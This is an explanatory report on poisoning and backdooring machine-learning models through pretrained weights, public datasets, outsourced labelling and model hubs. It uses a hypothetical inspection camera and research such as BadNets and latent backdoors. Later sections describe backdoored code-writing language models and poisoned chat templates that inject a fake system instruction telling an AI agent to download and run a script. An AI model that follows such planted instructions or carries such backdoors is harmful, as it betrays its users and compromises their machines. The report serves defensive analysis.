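# Data poisoning in industrial machine learning through pretrained models, shared datasets and outsourced data

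## How outside data and weights enter an industrial model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine learning model trained on it misbehaves. The attack is possible because the model learns its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training program goes through the examples, such as photographs of metal parts labelled "good" or "defective", and adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels. Someone who controls the examples therefore has some control over the weights, though much less than someone who supplies the weights directly.

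Industrial companies seldom produce all their training data and model weights themselves. Collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, and training a large network from random starting weights takes a lot of computing power. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives these as the reasons companies collect data from untrusted sources, build on models that others have trained, or hire someone else to do the training.

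### One camera, from download to retraining

In a hypothetical example, a company builds camera stations that photograph machined metal brackets and sort them into "pass" and "reject". It has sold one station to each of forty factories, and it trains and updates the model that the stations run. Such a company is called an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), and each station at a customer's site is called a field machine.

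The OEM's engineers begin with pretrained weights, the learned numbers of a model that someone else has trained and published. They download these from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish models and datasets. The network's feature extractor φ turns a photograph x into a list of numbers that describes its edges, textures and shapes, and its classifier f turns that list into a prediction, so the output is f(φ(x)). The downloaded φ is already good at describing pictures in general, but the engineers need a new f for brackets. Using pretrained weights to build a model for a new task is called transfer learning.

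The publisher could have altered those weights, as could an intruder in the publisher's account or a stranger who uploaded a doctored copy under a similar name. The engineers can check who published the file and compare its checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one the publisher gives. A match is good evidence that nobody changed the file after publication, but it doesn't show how the publisher trained the model.

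Next the engineers add 8,000 pictures of scratched and pitted metal from a public dataset. Its maintainers and contributors could have changed pictures or labels. If the dataset is only a list of links, the current owners of the linked websites could have done so too. Here the OEM can look through a sample and record the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, who changed it and how.

Most of the training data, 28,000 pictures, comes from a contractor whose twenty workers photograph and label brackets. Any of them can enter a wrong label, and anyone with an administrator's login to the labelling tool can change labels in bulk. Changing labels without changing the images is called label poisoning. The OEM can have two people label the same picture, mix in brackets whose condition it already knows, and keep a log of who set which label. Cinà and colleagues recommend such audit trails,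 along with limits on who may edit the data and some randomness in when and where it is collected.

Fine-tuning then trains the downloaded weights further on the new pictures. An employee with access to the training machines could interfere with this step. If the OEM outsources it, the outside firm controls both φ and f, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, points out. The OEM's main protection is a set of test pictures that the outside firm never sees.

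The finished model goes out to the forty factories. Someone with access to the update server could swap the file, but a digital signature would reveal the change. Once the model is in use, the people who handle the brackets can also affect its results, because they decide what the camera sees.

Finally, the stations send back another 4,000 pictures, along with the corrections that operators enter when they disagree with a verdict. The OEM adds these to its data, retrains the model and sends it out again. This retraining loop lets a customer's staff, or an intruder in a factory's network, influence the next version. The same risk exists for tractors and cars that send data back to their makers. Before each release, the OEM can compare the old and new models on a fixed set of reference brackets. It can also keep the pictures sorted by site and hold back those from any factory whose corrections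 differ sharply from the others'.

An AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers in a product, would put all these sources in one document. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as a countermeasure to poisoning, according to PromptRiskDB's third-party copy, *Poison Training Data*. The same page recommends tracking where datasets come from, checking the training data for altered pictures and labels, and thoroughly evaluating the finished model. Evaluation is less effective than it sounds, for reasons that depend on the attacker's goal.

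### What an attacker may want

An attacker may aim to make the model worse at everything, which researchers call indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker swaps labels between good and defective brackets, which shifts the model's boundary between the two. The stations then scrap sound parts and pass bad ones until the customers switch the stations off. Cinà and colleagues note that crude label-swapping needs many wrong labels to do much damage, and that so many wrong labels make people suspicious.

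A more careful attacker wants errors only on chosen inputs and leaves the model's other predictions intact. Shafahi and colleagues describe a method of such targeted poisoning in which every label is correct. The attacker takes a picture of a sound bracket, correctly labelled "pass", and adds faint noise until φ produces almost the same list of numbers for it as for one particular defective bracket. After training, the model classifies both as "pass". The method fails if the OEM adjusts φ as well as f, because the two lists then diverge. In their longer survey, Cinà and colleagues add that one should not expect attacks built for particular test pictures to work on others, even of the same class. This seems a serious limitation on a production line, where the light and the position of the part vary from shot to shot.

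A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger; otherwise the model works normally. Suppose a small share of the training pictures show defective brackets with a dot of green paint and the label "pass". The model learns its ordinary task but also learns to associate green dots with "pass", so it passes any defective bracket with a dot on it. In such an attack, the poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

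Suppose the OEM tests the model on 2,000 correctly labelled brackets, none with a trigger, and it gets 98% right. The test would reveal an attack that had lowered general accuracy to 90%. It could miss a loss of half a point, because chance alone typically moves a score on 2,000 pictures by about 0.3 of a point. A targeted attack on one picture changes the score by at most 0.05 of a point, and only if that picture is in the test set. A backdoor need not change the score at all, because the test contains no green dots. A model with an attack success rate of 100% can score 98%, the same as a model with no backdoor.

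A good score on clean pictures rules out a large general loss of accuracy but very little else, and it does so only if the test pictures really are clean. Cinà and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a company collects one pool of data and splits it into training and test sets. Poisoned pictures then end up in both. If a defective bracket with a green dot is labelled "pass" in the test set and the model outputs "pass", the scoring program counts the answer as correct.

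### How many companies leave these routes open

The best figures on exposure come from a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they put 43 questions to people who work directly with AI models or data. Of the 271 who replied, 70 completed only part of the survey. Nearly half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% used none. Asked about their training data, 71.6% said outsiders could not access it and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible.

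The survey covered many industries, and only 9.2% of the respondents' companies were in the automotive industry or supplied it, compared with 15.5% in healthcare and 13.7% in cybersecurity. The questionnaire offered "manufacturing" as an answer, but the paper doesn't report its share. The sample also leans towards Europe and English speakers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and the answers are three years old. They show that reusing other people's weights was common practice across industries, but any figure for makers of inspection cameras would be a guess.

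Grosse and colleagues used the survey answers to criticise their own field. Of the 16 poisoning papers in their comparison, 13 assumed an attacker who could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Among 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10 to 30% and 12 assumed less. To check how realistic these assumptions were, they asked respondents what share of their training data came from public sources, as a measure of what an outsider could alter. Most respondents reported a large share or none. The middle range, which most of the papers assumed, was the least common, at under 10.7% of respondents.

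That figure is less certain than it looks. The questionnaire printed in the paper's appendix has no option between "10%-15%" and "25%-50%", so a respondent with a share of 20% could not answer accurately, and the paper marks its number for the middle range as an estimate. The objection still seems sound, as the bracket camera example shows. Of the camera's 40,000 training pictures, the contractor as a firm could alter 70%, whoever controls the public dataset 20%, and the forty customers acting together 10%. But one dishonest labeller out of twenty could alter only 3.5%, and one dishonest customer 0.25%, so neither could carry out an attack that needs a tenth of the data. The threat from such attackers depends on how low a poisoning rate can be and still work, and Grosse and colleagues do cite a handful of papers in which less than 3% is enough.

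Training data that a company keeps closed can still be poisoned if some of it comes from public sources. In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the most common reason for thinking poisoning irrelevant to their work, given 14 times, was that nobody outside could reach the data. But among the 2023 respondents who kept their training data closed, only 47.1% took none of it from public sources. About 42% took at least 1% from there, and 17.4% took more than half. An attacker can alter such data at its origin without touching the company's systems, though nobody knows how well the companies check what they collect.

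Reused models give attackers a wider route. Someone who plants a backdoor in published weights alters none of the OEM's own data, so the argument about poisoning rates does not apply if the backdoor survives transfer learning, as some do. Experience with AI may not reduce this exposure either. In the 2023 survey, companies with more mature AI work tended to get less of their data from public sources, as did respondents who knew more about AI, but the researchers found no such relationship for the use of pretrained models.

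### The record of real attacks

Practitioners worry about poisoning, but few report experiencing it. It was the largest concern when Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, 17.3% said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but after reading the descriptions, the researchers counted only two cases (1.4% of respondents) as poisoning. One respondent mentioned systems "being retrained to provide false outputs" but gave no details. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort".

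This case closely resembles that of the contractor in the bracket example, and the motive doesn't require the involvement of a criminal or foreign state. However, the account is only about a sentence long and comes from an anonymous respondent, with no company or industry named. Another participant recalled something "kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be an accident. A badly configured filter had let one family of malware overwhelm the data.

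The public records contain little that is relevant to manufacturing. In May 2026 the PromptRiskDB copy of MITRE ATLAS listed three cases under training data poisoning. In 2016 Twitter users coordinated to feed abusive language to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2020 researchers at the security firm McAfee found that someone had flooded a virus-sharing platform with mutated variants of one piece of ransomware. Some of the variants could not run but were still classified as ransomware. The third case, from 2024, is a researchers' exercise on datasets distributed as web links. Tay is the closest in structure to an industrial retraining loop because its users also supplied its training data.

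The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, includes Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), which also covers a demonstration. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes a covert trade in poisoning large language models. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a web page from a security vendor, reports that none of the analyst and survey sources checked for the page gives an incidence figure, although the vendor has an incentive to make the threat look large.

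None of these records documents the deliberate poisoning of a manufacturer's model, but they are weak evidence that it has never happened. The ATLAS copy predates the catalogue's July 2026 release, and a case filed only under another technique would not appear on that page. Companies also publish little. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier and new reports into a database of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. They write that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and the application.

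Grosse and colleagues suggest that the list of incidents may be short partly because few companies open their data and models to outsiders. Alternatively, victims may not notice attacks, as one would expect with a backdoor that leaves test scores unchanged. The 2023 questionnaire asked people how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers scattered around 50 and the researchers set them aside as uninformative.

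## Pretrained weights that keep a backdoor after transfer learning

When the OEM in the bracket example builds on a downloaded network, it keeps the feature extractor φ and replaces the publisher's classifier with its own. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested this with traffic signs and found that part of the backdoor survived, even though the old classifier had held the link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

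### From US signs to Swedish signs

The three researchers first acted as the attacker, training Faster R-CNN, a standard network for finding and classifying objects, on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They poisoned the dataset by adding copies of some images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and giving each copy a randomly chosen wrong label.

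They then took the role of the victim, who downloads this network to classify Swedish signs into five categories. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers (φ) and retrained the three fully connected layers (the classifier) from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US network trained without the backdoor. The table gives the share of signs each network classified correctly.

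| Network | Clean signs | Signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| US, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| US, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, built on the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, built on the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, backdoor amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, backdoor amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Before the transfer, the square made the network misclassify signs almost every time. Afterwards, the network still classified 61.6% of signs with the square correctly, only 8.6 percentage points fewer than the Swedish network without the backdoor. On clean signs it was slightly more accurate than that network, so an accuracy test would give a buyer no reason to reject it.

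The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack. The researchers found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to pictures with the square. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before handing the network to the imaginary buyer. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, which was 25.1 points below the network without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell. The paper reports that loss as 3%, but its own figures show 4.4 points compared with the network without the backdoor.

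None of these versions lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives after the transfer, so the attack is crude when there are five kinds of sign. An inspection camera that can only pass or reject a part is more exposed, because any error on a defective bracket means passing it.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how easily someone could slip such a network to a buyer. They examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models, which listed 39 of them. Its download script compared each file with the published checksum, but 22 of the linked model pages gave no checksum at all. For one well-known model the checksum didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected an innocent cause, an author who had updated the file and forgotten the checksum. They recommended digital signatures and trusted sources,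 though a signature, like a checksum, is no protection against a dishonest publisher. (A model file can also contain malicious code, which is a separate problem from anything in the weights.)

### Why clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Gu and colleagues found that the yellow square activated the same groups of neurons in the Swedish network as in the US network. These neurons sit in the convolutional layers, which the buyer had frozen, so training did not change their weights. Engineers often freeze early layers because edges and textures look much the same in all kinds of pictures, and because training fewer weights takes less data.

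The retrained layers could in principle have learned to ignore these neurons, but clean data gives them no opportunity. In ordinary training, each step changes the weight w between a neuron and the next layer by

Δw = −ηaδ,

where a is the neuron's output, δ is the rate at which the error changes with the input to the next layer, and η is the step size. If no training picture contains the yellow square, a is zero or close to it every time, so w barely moves from its random starting value. Later a sign with a square turns the neuron on, and these untrained weights push the result in an arbitrary direction. Gu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results: the transfer weakened the attack, and amplifying the neurons strengthened it again.

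To train the backdoor away directly, the OEM would need correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger. It can't produce them because it doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

### Backdoors that wait for the buyer's class

A more ambitious attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer after the transfer, even one that the published model cannot give. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) call their method for this a latent backdoor. In one experiment, the attacker publishes a network that recognizes German traffic signs and expects someone to adapt it to US signs.

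Let g stand for the layers that the buyer will freeze and h for those that the buyer will retrain, so that the network computes h(g(x)). The attacker collects a few pictures t of the target class, say US stop signs, and adjusts g until any picture x with the trigger yields almost the same features as a real stop sign:

g(x with trigger) ≈ g(t).

The same training penalises mistakes on clean pictures, so the network keeps its normal accuracy. The attacker then restores the original German classifier. The published model therefore has no output for US stop signs, so testing its answers or scanning its list of classes does not reveal the backdoor.

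The buyer now trains a new h with "US stop sign" among its classes. Because h receives almost the same numbers for a triggered picture as for a stop sign, it produces almost the same output for both, whatever its weights. Training h on the buyer's own clean pictures of stop signs therefore completes the backdoor. Yao and colleagues create this match in features by altering φ, whereas Shafahi and colleagues' targeted attack creates a similar match by altering a training picture.

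The attack success rate on US signs was 100% when the attacker had 50 pictures of the target class and the buyer retrained the last two of eight layers. Accuracy on clean signs was 85.6%, against 84.7% for a network built on weights without a backdoor. The researchers repeated the test with smartphone photographs they had taken of stop signs in the street and again reached 100%. With a single photograph, the success rate averaged 67.1%.

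In face recognition the attack also succeeded every time, but the buyer's network recognised 91.8% of clean faces, compared with 97.4% using weights without the backdoor. Yao and colleagues call such accuracies comparable, though a buyer who had tried both sets of weights would probably prefer the ones without it. The attacker also had to compute the pattern of the trigger, which covered 4% of the picture, because random patterns worked less than 20% of the time.

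The attacker also has to guess which class the buyer will add, and the buyer has to freeze the right layers. Publishers routinely recommend which layers to freeze and buyers tend to follow the instructions, which makes the second condition easier to meet. To improve the odds of guessing correctly, an attacker can target several classes at once, but in a test on politicians' faces the success rate fell from nearly 100% with three targets to 60% with nine. In an inspection model, "sound metal part" is an easy class to predict. Yao and colleagues tested only digits, signs, faces and irises, so it is unclear whether pictures of other companies' parts would resemble the OEM's brackets closely enough for the attack to work.

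### Clean weights with poisoned fine-tuning data

Untampered pretrained weights don't protect an OEM whose own training data are poisoned. Public weights can even help the attacker, who can download the same φ and compute its output for any picture in advance. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much damage this allows. They froze an untampered φ and trained a single new layer on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, plus 1,500 poisoned images (3%).

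When φ was pretrained on the same photographs, accuracy fell 29.54 percentage points, from 89.71% to 60.17%. When it was pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger public collection, accuracy fell 39.35 points, from 93.03% to 53.68%. The ImageNet case is closer to what the OEM does. Lu and colleagues call the first case "fine-tuning" and the second "transfer learning", but they kept φ frozen in both.

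These losses come from an attack with no limit on how odd the poisoned images could look. The images were meaningless noise, with values about 100 times larger than normal, and a simple range check would remove them. When the images had to stay close to real ones, the losses shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points.

A better attack first finds the most harmful features, then alters real photographs until φ produces similar features from them. The loss was 6 to 14 points in the first case and 22 to 33 in the second, depending on how closely the altered photographs had to resemble the originals. About a tenth of the poisoned photographs in the second case still had abnormal values, so a range check would catch some of them.

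In the bracket example, 3% of the training data is 1,200 pictures, fewer than the 1,400 that one of the contractor's twenty labellers handles. But Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the rest of the training data and knows the training procedure, which may not be true of a labeller. The attack also lowers accuracy on everything, so the OEM would notice a loss of 20 points as soon as it tested the model on its 2,000 trusted pictures.

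### Inspection images, sensor data and language models since 2024

The two traffic-sign experiments used fairly small networks and frozen layers, but newer attacks try to work without frozen layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) targets vision encoders, the large networks that now often serve as φ, and assumes that the buyer will retrain every layer. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning in advance and looks for a trigger that has no effect on the published encoder but works on the fine-tuned copies. Finally, the attacker suppresses any backdoor behaviour still visible in the encoder before publishing it. Even thorough tests of the download could therefore miss the backdoor, because it is meant to work only after fine-tuning.

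Work on industrial inspection is thinner. The closest experiment appears to be *BadSAD* (2024), on anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal pictures look like and flags the rest. The detector computes

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²,

the squared distance between a picture's features and the centre c of the normal ones, and passes the picture if s(x) is below a threshold. The attack trains φ so that abnormal pictures with a trigger land near c, while abnormal pictures without one stay far away.

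*BadSAD* assumes that a malicious third party controls all of the training, so it applies more to an OEM that outsources its detector than to one that downloads a general-purpose φ and computes c from pictures of its own parts. In the second case, the attacker would have to guess roughly where c will lie, much as with a latent backdoor. It is still unknown whether that works for a part the attacker has never seen.

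Factories also use models that process sensor signals, such as vibration or current over time, and the trigger for these models is a shape in the signal. The earliest attack on pretrained models of this kind, BackTransfer, used triangular waves, and according to *BadTime* (2025) it carried over to the tasks others reused the models for. *TrojanTime* (2025) uses synthetic data, so the attacker no longer needs the original training data. *BadTime* plants a backdoor in models that make long-range forecasts, so that the trigger produces a false forecast. *Mind the Intention* (2026) applies the idea to forecasts used to control power distribution networks, where the attacker aims to disrupt the grid through wrong forecasts.

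Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight language model. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software company Semgrep, reportedly trained one to write insecure code. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably produce code that lets outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise.

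That account is second-hand, based on reporting by The Register. It doesn't name the model or say how often the backdoor worked beyond "reliably". It also doesn't give the number of clean examples used alongside the ten, so the poisoning rate can't be calculated. Paxton-Fear did the fine-tuning herself. Her experiment is good evidence that preparing a doctored model for others to download takes little effort, but it isn't evidence that ten examples hidden in an OEM's own data would have the same effect, or that the behaviour would survive further training by a buyer.

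AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a second test from mid-2026. The author backdoored five open-weight models of different designs, each with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models included the malicious addition in every output. They behaved normally on every other task the author tried. The trigger was an ordinary request, with no odd symbol for a user to notice. Requests involving a particular make of machine controller might serve as a trigger in the same way, though the test didn't include one.

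### What the defences catch

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the whole network instead of only its last layers. Yao and colleagues put a latent backdoor into the 14th layer of a 16-layer face recognition network and varied how many layers the buyer retrained. The attack success rate dropped to 0% once the buyer retrained any layer before the 14th. This worked better than any other defence they tried.

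This remedy assumes that the buyer has enough clean data, but most people use pretrained weights because they lack it. When the amount of data was fixed, accuracy on clean faces fell as the buyer retrained more layers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, note that full fine-tuning is usual for small models and becomes less practical as models grow. An OEM with 40,000 pictures and a modest network could probably fine-tune every layer, but a company adapting a large language model might not be able to.

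The 0% figure also doesn't hold for attacks designed to survive full fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* describes one such attack and cites an earlier one whose weights become active only after fine-tuning. For models of graphs (networks of linked items), *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the encoder weakened ordinary backdoors, but one built to persist kept a high success rate. Retraining the whole model is still worth doing where the data allow it, because it defeats the older and simpler attacks, but it doesn't prove that a model is clean.

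Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on normal pictures, like the three groups in the traffic-sign network. Fine-Pruning removes the least useful neurons and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Against the latent backdoor, the attack success rate began to fall only after a quarter of the neurons had been removed, and by the time the attack was disabled the network's accuracy was below 11.5%. This is probably because a latent backdoor shares most of its neurons with a real class. The trigger produces the features of that class, so removing the neurons responsible also destroys the network's ability to recognise it. Blurring every picture to disrupt the trigger worked somewhat better, but reducing the attack success rate to below 20% also reduced accuracy to below 65%.

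Other tools try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known of the older ones, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to a given class, and repeats this for each class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is suspect. The method needs some clean pictures and a model that already contains the target class, so nobody can use it on a published model with a latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues ran it on the buyer's finished network instead, and the pattern it reconstructed looked quite different from the real trigger. They give no detection rate for this test. They attribute the mismatch to the tool searching from the picture to the final label, while the attack works on intermediate features.

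Newer scanners have high reported detection rates under more favourable conditions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents DistScan, a tool for networks that find objects in a picture. These networks first propose many overlapping boxes, each with a class, and then delete the duplicates. A backdoor distorts the mix of classes among the raw boxes, so DistScan compares that mix with the one in the training data. It correctly classified 96.99% of 288 networks as clean or backdoored, 27.32 percentage points more than the next best method.

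DistScan needs only a few clean pictures, but it also needs the frequency of each class in the training data, which the buyer would have to get from the publisher, who may be the attacker. It can't check a bare feature extractor, which has no classes yet to compare. The 97% figure is also less reassuring when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 downloadable detection models had a backdoor and the scanner misjudged 3% of both the clean and the backdoored models, it would flag nearly all of the 10 and about 300 clean ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right. The true share of backdoored models is unknown.

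An OEM can check each picture as it arrives instead of judging the model. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) divides a picture into 256 patches, covers more and more of them, and tracks how the encoder's features change. In a triggered picture, the trigger dominates the features, so they hardly change at first, then shift abruptly once the trigger no longer dominates. The method needs no class names, training data or second picture, so it suits a frozen φ. However, it has to run the encoder many times for every bracket, and a fast production line may not allow enough time for that. This kind of check also leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to keep running for as long as the model is in use.

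Defences that examine the training data are of little use to someone who has only the weights. Activation clustering, which groups training examples by the neurons they excite, requires the full training set, including the poisoned part. Even with that data, clustering did not easily reveal the backdoors that *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) planted in network intrusion detectors by poisoning 1% or less of the training traffic. *TimeGuard* (2026) protects sensor forecasting models during training. It was evaluated against BackTime, an earlier forecasting attack, and leaves attacks like *BadTime* for future work.

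Buyers of language models usually rely on benchmark scores, which are also poor evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. A 2026 forum post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compared poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Their scores were about the same on three common benchmarks. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, the differences ranged from −7.5 to +10 points, so crude poisoning leaves traces, but a buyer without the matching clean model couldn't tell them from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. The post also describes backdoors trained to produce the same internal activity as a clean model, which would defeat tools that look for unusual neurons.

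Even a tester who happened to find the right trigger might see nothing wrong. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a language model that behaves normally for a set period after the trigger appears and then misbehaves about 99% of the time. Most tests check only the immediate answer to each input. To catch this behaviour, a tester would have to keep running the model and checking its answers after the trigger appears.

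## Models downloaded from public hubs

When the OEM's engineers download a network from a hub, they get a folder of files, the largest of which holds the weights. A configuration file describes the network's layers, another usually gives the size and brightness scale that input images need, and there may also be scripts. A language model also comes with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can hide code that runs on the engineers' computer, change the accompanying files, or publish weights that contain a backdoor. A malware scan can catch the hidden code and sometimes the changed files, but not the backdoor in the weights.

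### What a malware scan can find

Model files can contain code because Python programs often save models as pickle files, long the usual format for models built with the PyTorch library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call almost any function, so just opening the file can run an attacker's program. A scanner lists the functions the file would call, without calling them, and flags any that a model shouldn't need.

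Scanning works only as well as the list of suspicious functions. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model hubs, notes that scanners look for particular libraries and calls rather than analysing what the code does, so they can flag harmless files and miss harmful ones. The security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two scanners found no problem and a third apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. An OEM can avoid most of these problems by accepting only safetensors files, which contain numbers and a description of their layout but no executable code.

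Changes to the accompanying files are harder to spot because they may contain nothing that counts as malware. A chat template normally adds text to the conversation, so a harmful one only has to add different text. A scanner can flag an unusual condition or a hidden instruction in the template, but someone then has to judge whether it belongs there. For an inspection camera, the equivalent might be a valid brightness setting that makes shallow scratches disappear. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes altering the output of deployed models through such files alone, and notes that developers protect these files less often than weights.

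A malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the doctored network can have the same layers and the same number of weights as a clean one, and each weight is an ordinary number such as 0.031. The harm comes from how the weights act together, so finding the backdoor requires running the model or analysing its computations. Neural Cleanse and newer tools do this with mixed results.

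Some scan results include a category named "backdoor", which could mislead a buyer. Hugging Face displays results from Insights DB, a database of flagged models that the security company Protect AI runs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) explains that "backdoor" in this database means a hidden change to a model's architecture, the sequence of operations it performs. The software company JFrog describes such backdoors in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. A scanner can detect an operation that doesn't belong in the sequence. But a network that learned to associate green dots with "pass" performs the same operations as one without this association, so a clean result in this category is no evidence against a learned backdoor.

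### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and that the models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day.

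The scan looked for hidden instructions in chat templates and for data hidden behind the weights in GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 templates without running them, and that antivirus and pickle scanners had raised no alert on the malicious files.

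Two of the five models, from an account called Mir2k, used both methods. A program that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so a Windows program attached to the end doesn't affect the model or cause a warning. The account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates, then replaced these on 26 November with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. Running the command unpacked and started the hidden program, which gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer.

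The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had templates that added a fake system instruction when a user's message included a certain common phrase. The instruction was for an AI agent to download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program, so the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

Neither attack relied on altered weights. Malspark's repair tool removes the malicious templates and hidden data but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. The scan recognised these forms of tampering in five repositories on one day, but it didn't test for poisoned weights, so five isn't an estimate of how many models have them.

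The scan also had little to examine in models like the OEM's φ. Hiding data behind the weights in this way is specific to GGUF, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of the total. A network that only turns photographs into features normally has no chat template either.

The report's title refers to victims, but its text points out that the Hugging Face figure counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that nobody knows how many computers the attacks infected, and that merely loading a Mir2k file didn't start the hidden program. The count had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face took the models down on 29 November, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. On the same day, KIberblick found a copy of one of the timdedid models still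 available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

Hugging Face had known about poisoned templates for more than a year. Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security, described them publicly in July 2025 after reporting them to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Pillar says both declined to treat the problem as a flaw in their platforms and left users to vet what they download. It also warned that the template shown on a model's web page can differ from the one in the downloaded file, so users who check only the page may miss a poisoned template.

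A dedicated scanner helps but has limits. One such tool, c4nary, was tested by its developers on 137,698 templates, and its PyPI page warns that the tool's findings do not prove that a model is safe or malicious.

### Why popularity is poor evidence

An engineer who can't inspect a model's weights may reasonably go by the publisher's reputation, if the model really comes from that publisher. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* and found that they commonly chose models from leading technology companies, partly because they believed those companies cleaned their datasets carefully.

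In May 2026 Hugging Face hosted a counterfeit repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It copied the original description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

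HiddenLayer, a security company, considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that left one had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The company gives no comparable breakdown of the downloads, so the number made by real people is unknown.

Popularity seems easy to fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in late November 2026 in which accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Even 244,000 genuine downloads would not have shown who made the model or whether its weights were clean.

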